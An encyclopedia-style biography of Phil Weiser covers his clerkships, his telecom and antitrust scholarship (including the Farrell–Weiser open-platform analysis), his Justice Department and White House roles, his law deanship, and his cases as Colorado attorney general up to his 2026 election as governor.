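# Phil Weiser: from law professor and Obama official to Colorado attorney general and governor-elect

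## Legal training and the Colorado law faculty, 1990 to 2009

Phil Weiser is an American lawyer, former law professor and Democratic politician who has been Colorado's attorney general since January 2019. He was elected governor on 3 November 2026 and remains attorney general until he takes office on 12 January 2027. *Gov.-Elect Phil Weiser Announces 2027 Inauguration Week Events* (Singh 2026, Inaugural Committee) lists inaugural events from that day to 14 January. In Colorado, as in most US states, voters elect the attorney general, who sues on the state's behalf, defends its laws in court and enforces its consumer protection law. About 500 people worked in the office when Weiser took it over, according to NYU Law's *Colorado’s new Attorney General, Phil Weiser ’94, seeks to innovate*. The office also brings cases under antitrust law, which prohibits monopolisation, collusion and mergers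 that harm competition. Weiser had worked on antitrust and telecommunications for two decades before he first ran for office.

### Clerkships and the Justice Department

Weiser studied political science at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania and graduated in 1990. A mentor there told him that a legal education would help him work in public service. He later told NYU Law that he chose New York University after Steven Kelban, who then ran its Public Interest Law Center, described what the school offered students with that aim. His formal adviser was Richard Revesz, later the school's dean. He earned his law degree in 1994.

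He then moved to Colorado to clerk for Judge David Ebel of the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado and five neighbouring states. Law clerks are recent graduates who help a judge with research and draft opinions, usually for a year. Weiser says he never wanted to leave the state from his first day there, but his next job was in Washington, where he clerked at the Supreme Court for Justices Byron White and Ruth Bader Ginsburg in 1995–96.

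White had retired in 1993, and Ginsburg had taken his seat. A retired justice keeps an office at the Court and can still hire a clerk, but no longer votes on cases. Because this leaves the clerk with spare time, the clerk by custom also works for a sitting justice. White took one clerk a year, and that year it was Weiser, who also worked for Ginsburg.

From 1996 to 1998, Weiser was senior counsel to Joel Klein, the assistant attorney general in charge of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, according to *Phil Weiser*, a biographical page on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market. Most of the record of his work there concerns telephones. The author note to *Digital Crossroads*, a later book by Nuechterlein and Weiser, describes him as Klein's "principal telecommunications adviser". Randal Milch, then a senior lawyer at Bell Atlantic, remembers negotiating with him over the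 company's entry into the long-distance market.

Bell Atlantic was one of the regional companies that took over the local telephone lines when AT&T was broken up in 1984. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let these companies sell long-distance service in their own regions once they had opened their local networks to competitors, and the Justice Department advised the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national regulator, on whether they had done enough. Milch told NYU Law that Weiser was "dogged and smart and irritating to no end" and eventually "pushed us to the right place". The recollection is a friendly one in an alumni publication, but Milch was on the opposing side. Klein's division also sued Microsoft in May 1998, but neither account connects Weiser with that case.

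### Silicon Flatirons

In 1999 Weiser joined the University of Colorado Law School in Boulder and founded Silicon Flatirons, its centre for law, technology and entrepreneurship. The centre began as a conference series on technology policy. Silicon Flatirons' *Our Story* gives the first event's title as "Telecommunications Law for the Twenty-First Century" and describes a founding advisory board from technology and telecommunications companies, law firms and universities. The conference became an annual event called the Digital Broadband Migration, which ran until 2017. Vinton Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols, called it "the Davos of telecom".

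Weiser also started a student-edited law review, the *Journal on Telecommunications & High Technology Law*, whose first volume is dated 2002. It printed much of what speakers presented at the conferences. The journal, since renamed the *Colorado Technology Law Journal*, was still publishing in 2026.

The centre turned to entrepreneurship later. O'Reilly's excerpt from *Startup Communities*, a book by the investor Brad Feld, dates the change to 2005, when Weiser and his colleague Brad Bernthal concluded that entrepreneurs drove much of the innovation in software and the internet, and that a policy discussion without them was incomplete. They told Boulder's start-up companies to treat the centre as a resource and opened the building to them. Meetups, short courses and a competition for new ventures followed. For students, the centre supports the journal, summer internships and two legal clinics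 that offer supervised legal work. Silicon Flatirons' *Impact Report 2022* lists 19 events, 196 guest speakers and more than 2,500 attendees between July 2022 and June 2023, with 13 students on a summer programme in Washington.

Feld used to tease Weiser about the centre's name. Weiser would answer that a large enough donation could change it.

The joke raises a real issue, because donors pay for everything. Silicon Flatirons' *SF Supporter Levels and Perks* (2023) offers to put supporters' names or logos on the website, at public events and on printed materials. If a centre that debates how government should regulate telecommunications companies takes money from companies with a stake in the answer, it has an incentive not to offend them. Silicon Flatirons' *Our Supporters* describes the centre as "fully funded" by supporters and yet "staunchly unbiased and objective". Any centre would say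 this, so the guest list is better evidence. In 2022–23 it included people from Microsoft, Google, Meta and two telecommunications trade associations, but also from Public Knowledge and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, advocacy groups that often oppose them, along with serving and former federal officials. However, the list doesn't show which subjects were left off the programme.

### Who should apply federal telephone law

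Weiser's first major subject as a scholar was the Telecommunications Act of 1996. In it, Congress required established telephone companies to connect with new competitors and lease them parts of their networks. The FCC wrote general rules. When two companies could not agree on terms, a state utility commission arbitrated under federal law, and either company could challenge the result in federal court. Lawyers call this kind of arrangement cooperative federalism, in which federal law sets a framework and states carry it out with some discretion.

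When a state agency interpreted a federal statute, federal judges had to choose between accepting any reasonable reading and deciding the point afresh. Under the *Chevron* doctrine of 1984, courts at the time accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Weiser (1999) argued in *"Chevron," Cooperative Federalism, and Telecommunications Reform* that state agencies should get similar deference when Congress has invited them to interpret federal law subject only to review in federal court. He accepted that one federal statute might then mean different things in different states. He wrote that uniformity is "a goal and not an absolute mandate", and that Congress invites states to experiment when it gives them this much room. He also thought the courts were not being entirely straightforward, because they refused in theory to defer to state agencies but kept finding ways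 to do so in practice.

He published two longer treatments in 2001. Weiser (2001), in *Towards a Constitutional Architecture for Cooperative Federalism*, an article in the *North Carolina Law Review*, started from a mismatch. Judges still talked as though state and federal government occupied separate spheres, while Congress kept passing statutes that mixed them. He expected the mismatch to produce trouble at three points:

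- where a state agency gets its legal authority to carry out federal law;
- how such programmes fit with the rule that Congress may not commandeer state governments, that is, order them to run federal programmes;
- whether states may administer federal law with no supervision from the federal executive.

He proposed that courts accept these programmes openly and build doctrine around them. He drew on the economist Albert Hirschman's account of how people respond to an organisation that disappoints them, through exit, voice or loyalty. He emphasised exit, arguing that a state should be free to opt out of a federal programme.

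*Federal Common Law, Cooperative Federalism, and the Enforcement of the Telecom Act* (Weiser 2001), published that December in the *New York University Law Review*, examined the role of judges. Federal courts had become more reluctant to make their own law and more willing to defer to agencies. Weiser linked both trends to the rise of cooperative federalism and asked courts to coordinate with federal and state regulators.

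The obvious objection to Weiser's position is that telephone networks cross state lines. Cato Institute's *Will “States’ Rights” Derail Telecom Deregulation?* does not mention Weiser, but its criticism of an FCC decision that enlarged the states' role also applies to the weak point in his position. It objects to 51 separate state agencies having authority over national carriers, and points out that federalism also includes federal power over interstate commerce. A company that has to satisfy 51 interpretations of one statute bears a real cost, even if uniformity is a stated goal.

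Weiser's later work gave this more support. In *A Digital Age Communications Act Paradigm for Federal-State Relations*, Dixon and Weiser (2006) proposed a single federal framework that would limit what states could do. It would leave them the most freedom in consumer protection, where Dixon and Weiser thought federal regulators had the least advantage. The article presented the plan of a working group, some of whose members accepted the cooperative model only in part, so it is poor evidence that Weiser had changed his mind, though its emphasis differs a good deal from that of his 1999 work.

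Events have since gone against the broader version of his argument. Santorelli (2026), in the journal Weiser founded, recounts that the FCC and Congress settled on national regulation for more advanced communications services, with limited roles for states and localities. In 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, ending the doctrine Weiser had wanted to extend to the states.

### When a monopolist opens its platform

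Weiser's antitrust work addressed another problem in the same industry. In 2002 the FCC was deciding whether to make cable and telephone companies open their broadband lines to rival internet providers. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, among others, argued that it should. Chicago School economists had, since the 1970s, persuaded antitrust courts to worry less about firms expanding into neighbouring markets. They argued that network owners would grant access anyway wherever it was efficient. Farrell and Weiser (2003), in *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies*, tried to work out when each side is right. Weiser's collaboration with Joseph Farrell, a Berkeley economist, grew out of the first two Silicon Flatirons conferences. The article appeared in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, after a working paper of the same title by Farrell and Weiser (2002).

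They call something like an operating system, a game console or a broadband line a platform, and anything people use with it an application. They start from a principle they call ICE, for "internalization of complementary efficiencies", which holds that good applications make a platform more valuable, so its owner can charge more for it. For example, competing game studios might make a monopolist's console worth $100 to each buyer, while a monopoly in games would make it worth only $70. Shutting out the studios would then reduce what the console maker can charge for the console by $30 a buyer, so it would not do that to earn $20 a buyer on games.

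Suppose a monopolist's platform costs nothing to provide and is worth 10 to a user. The monopolist's own application adds 4, competing outside applications add 6, and any application costs 1 to supply. If the monopolist opens the platform and outsiders sell at cost, the user gets 16 of value, pays 1 for the application, and will pay up to 15 for the platform. If the monopolist excludes outsiders, the user will pay at most 14 for the platform and application together, which leaves the monopolist 13 after the cost of 1. It is therefore in the monopolist's own interest to open the platform.

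If a regulator caps the price of the platform at 10, the owner earns 10 by keeping the platform open. By closing it, the owner can charge 10 for the platform and 4 for its own application, spend 1, and keep 13.

| | Owner earns | User gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, open | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| No cap, closed | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Cap of 10, open | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Cap of 10, closed | 13 | 0 | 13 |

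The cap reduces what the owner can earn from openness but not from exclusion, because the application's price is unregulated. With the cap, the owner gains 3 by closing the platform and the user loses 5, a net loss of 2.

Even the Chicago School accepted this exception. Farrell and Weiser call it Baxter's Law, after William Baxter, the Justice Department official who championed the settlement that broke up AT&T. Regulators held down the price of local telephone service, so AT&T had reason to take its profit elsewhere, for instance by renting telephones to customers at inflated rates. The FCC eventually stopped AT&T from requiring customers to rent its telephones. Farrell and Weiser note that AT&T's long-distance rates were also regulated, so the textbook story does not fit the case as neatly as people assume.

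Farrell and Weiser list eight exceptions. Some concern the owner's fear of future rivals. Netscape's web browser made Microsoft's Windows more useful in the short run, but it could in time have helped other operating systems compete, and Microsoft set out to exclude it. Another exception concerns pricing. A cable company that allowed streaming video over its modems would find it harder to charge high mark-ups for premium channels, and they quote an AT&T cable executive who said the company had not spent $56 billion "to get the blood sucked out of its veins". Another is incompetence, and Apple's refusal to license its operating system in the early 1980s may be an example. They think antitrust should guard against monopolists who are bad at business as well as greedy ones, since customers have nowhere else to go in either case.

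Antitrust law itself creates the most surprising exception. Suppose the owner can make $10 a customer by monopolising applications, and thinks openness is equally likely to be worth $5 or $12. If it is free to change its mind, it should open the platform and close it again if openness turns out to be worth only $5. Ignoring the trial period, that strategy is worth $11 on average. But antitrust courts treat a firm that closes an open platform more harshly than one that never opened it. An owner who expects to be unable to close the platform again compares $10 with an average of $8.50, and never opens it.

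Farrell and Weiser offered the FCC three coherent policies for dealing with the eight exceptions. It could act like an antitrust court and intervene only when a careful investigation shows compellingly that ICE fails and that a remedy would do more good than harm. It could protect open platforms across the board, as Lessig wanted, or it could trust platform owners across the board. Farrell and Weiser did not choose among the three, though Weiser had argued for the case-by-case approach in an earlier piece, which they cite in a footnote. They acknowledged that somebody can plausibly claim an exception in a wide range of cases, which makes that approach difficult. A blanket rule may work better if regulators cannot tell good claims from bad, and the article offers no way to measure how well they can. Farrell and Weiser saw little sign that the FCC had balanced benefits and harms carefully when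 it changed its rules, from the 1970s on, for telephone companies in the computing business.

*Digital Crossroads*, which Weiser wrote with Jonathan Nuechterlein, a former deputy general counsel of the FCC, covers telecommunications law and policy more broadly. Its second edition came out in 2013, and Santorelli still cited the book in 2026.

By the end of the decade Weiser was writing about innovation in general. In a March 2009 Truth on the Market post about a book by the law professor Michael Carrier, he wrote that everyone now agreed with the economist Joseph Schumpeter that innovation and entrepreneurship were important, but that Schumpeter had left no theory that translates easily into policy. That July he took leave from Boulder and returned to the Antitrust Division.

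## Federal antitrust and White House posts and the law school deanship, 2008 to 2016

Weiser worked on Barack Obama's presidential transition before he took leave from Boulder. After Obama won the election in November 2008, his transition team sent small groups into the federal agencies to prepare for the change of government. *Obama-Biden Transition Project* (2008), a list of the transition's staff, names Weiser and Susan Ness, a former FCC commissioner, as joint leads for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC enforces consumer protection law and shares civil antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department's Antitrust Division.

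This kind of review is for gathering information, not making policy. *Obama-Biden Transition Project Annotated Outline for Independent Regulatory Agencies’ “Users’ Manual”* (2008), a memo, told reviewers to interview officials, collect documents and write a paper of at most 25 pages setting out the agency's main choices, since "anything longer is unlikely to be read". The reviewers' paper was meant to help the agency's next head through Senate confirmation and the first year in office.

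The memo called for particular care at independent agencies such as the FTC, which Weiser reviewed. Reviews of these agencies served mainly to inform the president-elect's appointments. At every agency, reviewers could not ask for non-public information about lawsuits or enforcement, or try to influence decisions. They also agreed never to discuss the work with the press without permission.

### Deputy in the Antitrust Division

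In April 2009 the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Senior Leadership Named* announced Weiser as one of four deputies to Christine Varney, the new assistant attorney general for antitrust. Two deputies oversaw civil cases, and the economist Carl Shapiro oversaw economic analysis. Weiser was responsible for international, policy and appellate matters, which meant dealing with foreign competition authorities, advising other parts of government and developing the division's arguments in the appeals courts. He had earlier been special counsel to the cable company Cablevision and a special master for Colorado's utilities regulator.

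He explained the job to antitrust lawyers that November in *Antitrust Doctrine, Competition Policy, and International Dialogue* (Weiser 2009). He described the work as what "we" had done, though some of it had started without him.

One example was a brief about Cipro, an antibiotic sold by Bayer. When a generic drug maker challenges a patent, the patent's owner can settle the case by paying the challenger to stay off the market. Suppose a drug earns $100 million a year when only its owner sells it, but the two companies would earn a combined $60 million if they competed. If they agree not to compete, they have an extra $40 million a year to share, paid by patients and insurers. Federal law gives the first challenger a head start over other generic makers, so paying off that one company can protect even a weak patent.

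The federal appeals court in New York had held that such deals were exempt from antitrust law unless the patent claim was baseless. The division asked the court to presume them illegal. The companies could rebut the presumption by showing that the settlement kept about as much competition as they would have expected from fighting the case to judgment, for instance by letting the generic drug onto the market before the patent expired. The court ruled for Bayer in April 2010. In a different case in 2013, the Supreme Court rejected both near-immunity and a presumption of illegality. The division filed the Cipro brief on 6 July 2009, the month Weiser arrived, so other people must have done most of the work.

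He has a better claim to some part in the government's September 2009 brief in *American Needle*, a Supreme Court case involving the National Football League. The solicitor general files the government's briefs in that court, however, so the division's appellate lawyers were only some of the contributors. The league argued that its teams were a single business for antitrust purposes and so could not conspire with one another. The government answered that the teams should count as one only if they had effectively merged the activity in question and the restriction left competition outside that activity largely unaffected, a test few arrangements would pass. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the league's argument in May 2010, after Weiser had left the division.

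Weiser also told the lawyers that advising regulators and legislators could matter as much as winning an antitrust case. His example, again from before his appointment, was a set of rules Michigan considered in 2008. Nobody could have opened a proton-beam cancer centre unless a majority of the state's nine largest radiation providers agreed to collaborate, and existing providers would have had reason to delay a competitor. The division objected, and the governor vetoed the measure, citing the same analysis. Antitrust law often exempts restrictions that a state has adopted, so a lawsuit would probably have failed if the rules had taken effect.

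Weiser also co-chaired the mergers group of the International Competition Network, through which competition authorities agree on good practice. He wanted the authorities to settle on a common approach before they reached conflicting decisions.

He also helped rewrite the Horizontal Merger Guidelines, which explain how the division and the FTC judge mergers between competitors. The Department of Justice said the last major revision was in 1992 and that five public workshops would be held to assess whether the text still matched practice. Weiser, Shapiro and another deputy, Molly Boast, represented the division. The FTC's team included Joseph Farrell, who had written about open platforms with Weiser.

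The agenda in the FTC's *Horizontal Merger Guidelines Review Project* lists Weiser as moderator of a January 2010 session on market concentration. The agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the results. Four equal companies give 4 × 25², or 2,500. If two merge, the figure rises to 50² + 25² + 25², or 3,750. The session dealt with how much a high figure should count against a merger before anyone looks at other evidence. One panellist, Mark Cooper of the Consumer Federation of America, was also a fellow of Silicon Flatirons.

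The agencies issued the new guidelines in August 2010. Under the old ones, they presumed harm when a merger raised the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800. The new thresholds were 200 points and 2,500, so the presumption covered fewer mergers. Weiser had left his antitrust post by then, and the fact that he moderated a session does not show that he favoured the change.

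### The farm workshops

Weiser gave his first speech in the post to a farm audience in St. Louis on 7 August 2009. The text, *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Phil Weiser’s Speech At OCM Conference* (Weiser 2009), set out plans for joint workshops with the Department of Agriculture on competition in farming. He reminded listeners that anger at the Chicago "beef trust" had helped pass the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, in 1890.

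Many farmers cared most about buyer power. A company that dominates the purchase of cattle can push down the price by buying fewer of them. Ranchers then earn less, and consumers may pay more because less beef reaches the shops. Weiser's example was a merger between the meatpackers JBS and National Beef, which the division had sued to stop in October 2008. The merger would have left three companies with more than 80 per cent of the country's capacity for packing grain-fed cattle. The two meatpackers dropped the deal.

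Weiser listed other questions for the workshops: who controlled the seed business, what happened when one company owned several stages of production, whether the government was properly enforcing a 1921 law on livestock markets, and whether farmers could see enough of the prices other people were getting. He said he was "a firm believer" in transparency but added that a few large companies selling the same product can use published prices to coordinate. He told the audience he "cannot promise any particular answers or results".

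The first workshop took place in Ankeny, Iowa, on 12 March 2010. The programme in the Department of Justice's *Ag Workshops* (2010) lists Weiser as moderator of a panel on contracts, transparency and buyer power, and as giving closing remarks with an Agriculture Department official. Brian Buhr, an economist on Weiser's panel, suggested that better information technology could make open-market prices more useful and substitute for further price-reporting rules, according to Faegre Drinker's *DOJ/USDA Workshop Focuses on Agricultural Competition, Concentration and Integration*.

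Farm Progress (2010) reported that some people had dismissed the event in advance as a "dog and pony" show, and that the officials who attended were noncommittal about what they would do next. That was consistent with what Weiser had said in St. Louis, though it can't have satisfied farmers who had travelled from Alabama and Washington state to speak.

Four more workshops followed that year, all after Weiser had left the division. The largest, on livestock, drew more than 1,700 people to Fort Collins, Colorado. In *Assistant Attorney General for the Antitrust Division Christine Varney Delivers Closing Remarks*, Varney thanked her special counsel Mark Tobey for leading the series. Weiser's part was to announce the questions and help run the opening day.

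The Department of Justice's *Competition and Agriculture* (2012) reported on the five workshops and more than 18,000 public comments. Many speakers blamed past mergers for their troubles, and one panellist in Wisconsin said merger policy had been "broken for 10 years, if not 20 or 30". Others disagreed, including a Wisconsin dairy farmer who had plenty of buyers for his milk. The department renewed its commitment to enforcement but concluded that many of the problems, perhaps most, lay outside antitrust law, which protects competition and does not directly protect fairness or farm incomes. Varney had by then pointed to a joint task force with the Agriculture Department and advice on its new livestock rules. The sceptics had a point, since these results were modest for so large an exercise, although its stated aim had been to listen and learn.

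### Broadband and the White House

Weiser's oldest subject came up again in January 2010, when the FCC was writing a national broadband plan. The Justice Department advised the agency that the "primary tool for promoting broadband competition should be freeing up spectrum", according to Next TV's *Justice Joins NTIA in Promoting Spectrum Reallocation*. Telephone and cable companies dominated home internet access, and laying new wires to every house was expensive, so wireless companies were the most likely new competitors. More spectrum, the radio frequencies that wireless services use, would lower their costs.

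The department warned that the extra spectrum might do little for competition if the dominant companies bought it up. The Benton Institute's *DOJ's Measured comments on National Broadband Plan* highlighted the suggestion that spectrum might be worth most if new rivals held it. The department also wanted the FCC to study the prices people actually paid, consider standard labels like those on food, and watch places with only one or two providers. It was wary of regulating the price of home internet access. That fits Weiser's work with Farrell, in which a price cap gave a network's owner a reason to shut out other companies' services.

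Internet News' *Justice Department Urges FCC to Free Spectrum* attributed the advice to Varney. Weiser probably contributed, since advising regulators was part of his job and he knew more about telecommunications law than most people in Washington, but it is unclear how much of the argument was his. The NTIA (2010), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, cited the filing in its own letter to the FCC the same day.

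In April 2010 Weiser moved to the White House as senior adviser for technology and innovation to the director of the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy among the departments and advises the president. The director was Lawrence Summers, and Gene Sperling succeeded him in January 2011. Weiser ran no agency, so his influence depended on persuading other officials.

The administration's main decisions in his field concerned wireless spectrum and patents. In June 2010 Obama ordered federal agencies to help make 500 megahertz of spectrum available for wireless broadband within ten years. In February 2011 he announced a wider plan for wireless access, including auctions in which broadcasters could give up frequencies for a share of the proceeds. Congress authorised those auctions in 2012. It also passed a major patent reform, the America Invents Act, which Obama signed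 in September 2011, three months after Weiser left.

The spectrum plan and the patent law both fell within Weiser's field, but his own share in them is harder to establish. Aneesh Chopra, the president's first chief technology officer, named him in a White House blog post on technical standards in March 2010, while Weiser was still at the Justice Department, and in another on innovation that June. Weiser was on the agenda of an event at the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December, and in May 2011 he wrote a White House blog post about Boulder's start-up companies. These sources show that he worked on standards and innovation policy and spoke for the council in public, but not that he wrote the plan or the law.

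### Dean of the law school

Weiser returned to Boulder in June 2011 as the law school's fifteenth dean, succeeding David Getches. The recession had cut hiring at law firms, graduates with large debts were struggling to find legal work, and applications to American law schools fell for most of his five years as dean. A dean could admit fewer students, accept weaker ones or try to make the degree worth more to employers.

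Several of Weiser's programmes took the last approach. The Tech Lawyer Accelerator taught students business and technology skills over the summer and placed them with employers, many of them technology companies. The Corporate Counsel Intensive Institute focused on legal work inside companies. Both built on the links with local business he had made through Silicon Flatirons. Such programmes can help the students who get places, but they can do little about a national shortage of legal jobs.

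He also organised a conference for Colorado's judges and practising lawyers, and worked with the school's Byron White Center to set up the Stevens Lecture, which brought four Supreme Court justices to Boulder. In November 2012 the magazine *The National Jurist* named him one of 25 finalists for its list of the most influential people in legal education.

Weiser announced in August 2015 that he would step down as dean, and he left in July 2016. He later told NYU Law that the deanship had been crucial preparation for running the attorney general's office, because both jobs required him "to listen, and to build relationships". The comparison is reasonable, since a dean has little power to give orders to tenured professors, but Weiser had been attorney general for only two months when he made it.

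He went back to teaching as Hatfield Professor of Law and to running Silicon Flatirons. In January 2017 the university also chose him to lead a campus-wide initiative on innovation and entrepreneurship. His research had turned to the "importance of entrepreneurial leadership in government", according to Silicon Flatirons' profile of him. He was running for attorney general within months of the January appointment.

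## Elections and lawsuits as attorney general, 2017 to 2026

Weiser had never held elected office when he began his campaign for attorney general in 2017. The Republican incumbent, Cynthia Coffman, later decided to run for governor, which left the seat open. Weiser promised to sue the Trump administration when it broke the law, which fit his years of writing about the states' role in federal programmes. Two months into the job, he told NYU Law that voters wanted him to "protect Colorado values, including when the federal government acts illegally".

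His main opponent for the Democratic nomination was Joe Salazar, a state representative whom Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed. Weiser won 53 per cent of the delegates at the party's state assembly in April 2018, to Salazar's 37 per cent. John Hickenlooper, the outgoing Democratic governor, took the unusual step of endorsing Weiser eight days before the June primary. Weiser won it by 298,048 votes to 292,912, a margin of 0.9 percentage points.

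In November he beat the Republican George Brauchler by 1,285,464 votes to 1,124,757, or 51.6 per cent to 45.1. Brauchler was the district attorney for Denver's southern suburbs and had prosecuted the gunman who killed 12 people in an Aurora cinema in 2012. He argued, correctly, that Weiser had no experience as a prosecutor, but local district attorneys prosecute most crimes in Colorado, while the attorney general's lawyers mainly handle civil cases and criminal appeals. Weiser became the first Democrat in the post since Ken Salazar left it for the US Senate in January 2005.

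In his first weeks he dropped Coffman's challenge to the Clean Power Plan, an Obama-era policy on carbon emissions, and joined 15 other states in suing over Trump's emergency declaration for a border wall. He also appointed a chief innovation officer, and told NYU Law that every attorney general's office would have one within 20 years.

In 2022 the Republicans nominated another prosecutor, John Kellner, who had succeeded Brauchler as district attorney. Coffman endorsed Weiser, who won by 54.7 per cent to 43.0, nearly doubling his previous margin.

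### Google, supermarkets and rents

Weiser's largest competition case was against Google. In December 2020, he and Nebraska's Republican attorney general led a coalition of 38 attorneys general that sued the company in federal court in Washington, where the Justice Department had sued two months earlier. Both suits alleged that Google protected its monopoly in web search by paying Apple, phone makers and others to make it the default search engine. Few people change the default, so a rival that isn't the default gets fewer searches and has less data with which to improve its results. In 2003, Weiser and Farrell had listed the fear of future rivals as one reason a monopolist might shut out other companies.

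The states separately alleged that Google's tool for buying search advertisements treated Microsoft's search engine worse than Google's, and that Google held back specialised services such as Yelp. Judge Amit Mehta rejected both claims, but in August 2024 he ruled for the Justice Department and the states on the central claim, finding that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly through the default contracts.

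The remedy was milder than the plaintiffs wanted. In September 2025 Mehta barred exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default placement. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and states cross-appealed in February.

On 14 February 2024, Weiser sued in Denver District Court, a state court, to block Kroger's $24.6 billion purchase of Albertsons. The FTC filed its own suit in Oregon twelve days later. Kroger owns King Soopers and Albertsons owns Safeway, two of Colorado's biggest supermarket chains. The companies offered to sell 579 stores to C&S Wholesale Grocers, which mostly supplied other companies' stores and ran few of its own. Weiser argued that C&S could not replace Albertsons as a competitor.

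The Denver judge held a trial that autumn on Weiser's request to block the merger, but had not ruled by 10 December, when a federal judge in Oregon and a state judge in Washington blocked it in cases brought by others. Albertsons called off the deal the next day.

Weiser worked with the federal government from the start in the RealPage case. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Colorado, seven other states and the Justice Department sued it in federal court in North Carolina in August 2024. They alleged that competing landlords gave the software private data on their rents and vacancies, and that RealPage used the data to recommend prices to all of them. A landlord with empty flats would normally cut the rent. If the landlord follows the software instead, and expects competitors to do the same, rents can stay high without the landlords ever meeting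 to fix them.

The plaintiffs added six large landlords to the lawsuit in January 2025, including Greystar, which operates more than 45,000 rental units in Colorado. Greystar reached a settlement with Colorado and other states that November. The same month, the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage that would limit how the software could use competitors' private data but would not impose a fine.

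Weiser also pursued landlords over fees. In a separate case with the FTC, Greystar paid Colorado more than $1 million and agreed to advertise the full monthly cost of a flat, after the state alleged that it hid mandatory charges until tenants had signed a lease. In a smaller case, Baron Property Services, which the state accused of charging tenants for insurance they already had, repaid about $7,300 to 368 people, roughly $20 each, and paid the state $67,635.

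### Opioid settlements

Colorado sued Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, in 2018 under Coffman. In July 2019 Weiser added eight members of the Sackler family, which owned the company, and several former executives as defendants. The new complaint alleged that they had dismissed warnings about addiction to increase sales. It cited Colorado's laws on consumer protection, organised crime and fraudulent transfers. Fraudulent-transfer laws allow courts to recover money that owners took out of a company to keep it from people with claims against it, and the Sacklers had taken more than $10 billion out of Purdue.

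Purdue filed for bankruptcy that September, which halted the suits against it. Under an early plan, the Sacklers would have paid up to $6 billion in exchange for protection from further opioid suits, even by people who had not agreed to the deal. The Supreme Court rejected the plan in June 2024, holding that a bankruptcy court cannot give such protection to people who are not bankrupt themselves unless those with claims against them consent. In November 2025, a bankruptcy judge approved a new $7.4 billion settlement, which lets people refuse the deal and keep their claims against the family.

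States, usually acting as a group, also settled with drug distributors, pharmacies and manufacturers other than Purdue. By April 2026, the opioid suits that Weiser filed or joined had secured more than $912 million for Colorado, including at least $32 million from Albertsons, which runs pharmacies in its supermarkets. The companies will pay much of the money over many years.

Weiser's office agreed with local governments in 2021 on how to divide Colorado's opioid settlement money. Regional bodies get 60 per cent, cities and counties get 20 per cent directly, and the state government and a fund for facilities such as treatment centres get 10 per cent each. Weiser had told NYU Law in 2019 that Colorado was jailing people because they were addicted to opioids and needed to offer them treatment instead.

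### Two Supreme Court arguments

A state's solicitor general usually argues its cases at the US Supreme Court. Weiser argued two himself, winning the first and losing the second.

*Colorado Department of State v. Baca* arose from the 2016 presidential election. Americans vote for electors, who then choose the president, and Colorado law requires its electors to support the candidate who won the state. Hillary Clinton won Colorado, but an elector named Micheal Baca voted for John Kasich, a Republican, as part of an effort to stop Trump with a compromise candidate. State officials discarded his vote and replaced him. In 2019 the Tenth Circuit, where Weiser had once clerked, held that states may appoint electors but may not remove one for his vote.

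Weiser argued the case by telephone in May 2020, during the pandemic. He said the power to appoint electors includes the power to set conditions and enforce them. Otherwise, he said, a state might have to count the vote of an elector it knew had taken a bribe. The Court ruled 8–0 for Colorado that July, holding that a state may enforce an elector's pledge. It explained its reasons in a companion case from Washington state. Lawrence Lessig, the scholar whose views on open broadband lines Weiser had examined in 2003, argued for the electors in that case.

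*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) was about threats. Over two years Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to Coles Whalen, a Colorado singer who did not know him. Some suggested that he was watching her, and others told her to die. She blocked him repeatedly, but he kept opening new accounts, and she eventually cancelled performances. A jury convicted him of stalking.

The First Amendment does not protect true threats. To decide whether Counterman's messages were true threats, the Colorado courts had asked only whether a reasonable person would find them threatening. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the state also had to prove something about Counterman's state of mind. Weiser argued that it did not, partly because a deluded stalker may not realise he is frightening anyone.

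The Court ruled against him 7–2. It held that a state must show at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker knew there was a substantial risk that others would take the words as threats and spoke anyway. The majority worried that people would otherwise avoid lawful speech for fear of misjudging how it would sound. The Court set aside the judgment and sent the case back to Colorado. The defeat was limited, since Counterman had wanted the Court to require knowledge or intent, which are harder to prove.

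### Suing the second Trump administration

Weiser brought 11 suits against the federal government during Trump's first term. *Colorado Sues Trump Administration Over Housing Assistance Rule* (Toomer, 2026) reports that he has brought nearly 90 since Trump returned to office in January 2025 and has so far succeeded in more than 50. The article describes a suit that 23 states filed on 23 November 2026 against a rule that would deny federal housing assistance to a whole household if one member is an ineligible immigrant. The government already limits the subsidy for these households to their eligible members. The attorneys general estimated that 340 Colorado households could lose their assistance.

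Colorado Attorney General's *Defending Colorado*, the office's own tracker, listed 80 suits on 8 September 2026, with 45 successful to date, 8 unsuccessful and 27 pending. Weiser was therefore ahead in 85 per cent of the cases with a result. An official has an incentive to count generously, but a separate tally by The Colorado Sun (2025) gave a similar figure. On 17 June 2026, it showed that courts had at least partly blocked the administration's policies in 36 of 66 cases, or 82 per cent of those with a ruling, and left them in place in 8.

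The newspaper also notes that most of these rulings are preliminary. Judges often decide whether a policy can take effect while a case continues, and a state that wins at that stage can still lose the case. Twenty of the 36 are about funding cuts. The eight in which the policies remained in place include challenges to mass firings of federal employees, cuts to National Science Foundation grants, and the cancellation of a $7 billion solar programme.

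Weiser brought nearly all the suits jointly with other states, so the tally reflects the coalition's record more than his own. The coalition has done better than other plaintiffs. Pagosa Daily Post's *State Attorneys General File 100th Lawsuit Against Trump Administration* cites a count of more than 700 suits against the administration, with its policies still in effect in more than 400 of them. States have probably done better partly because they have large legal staffs and can choose where to sue.

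### The public health grants

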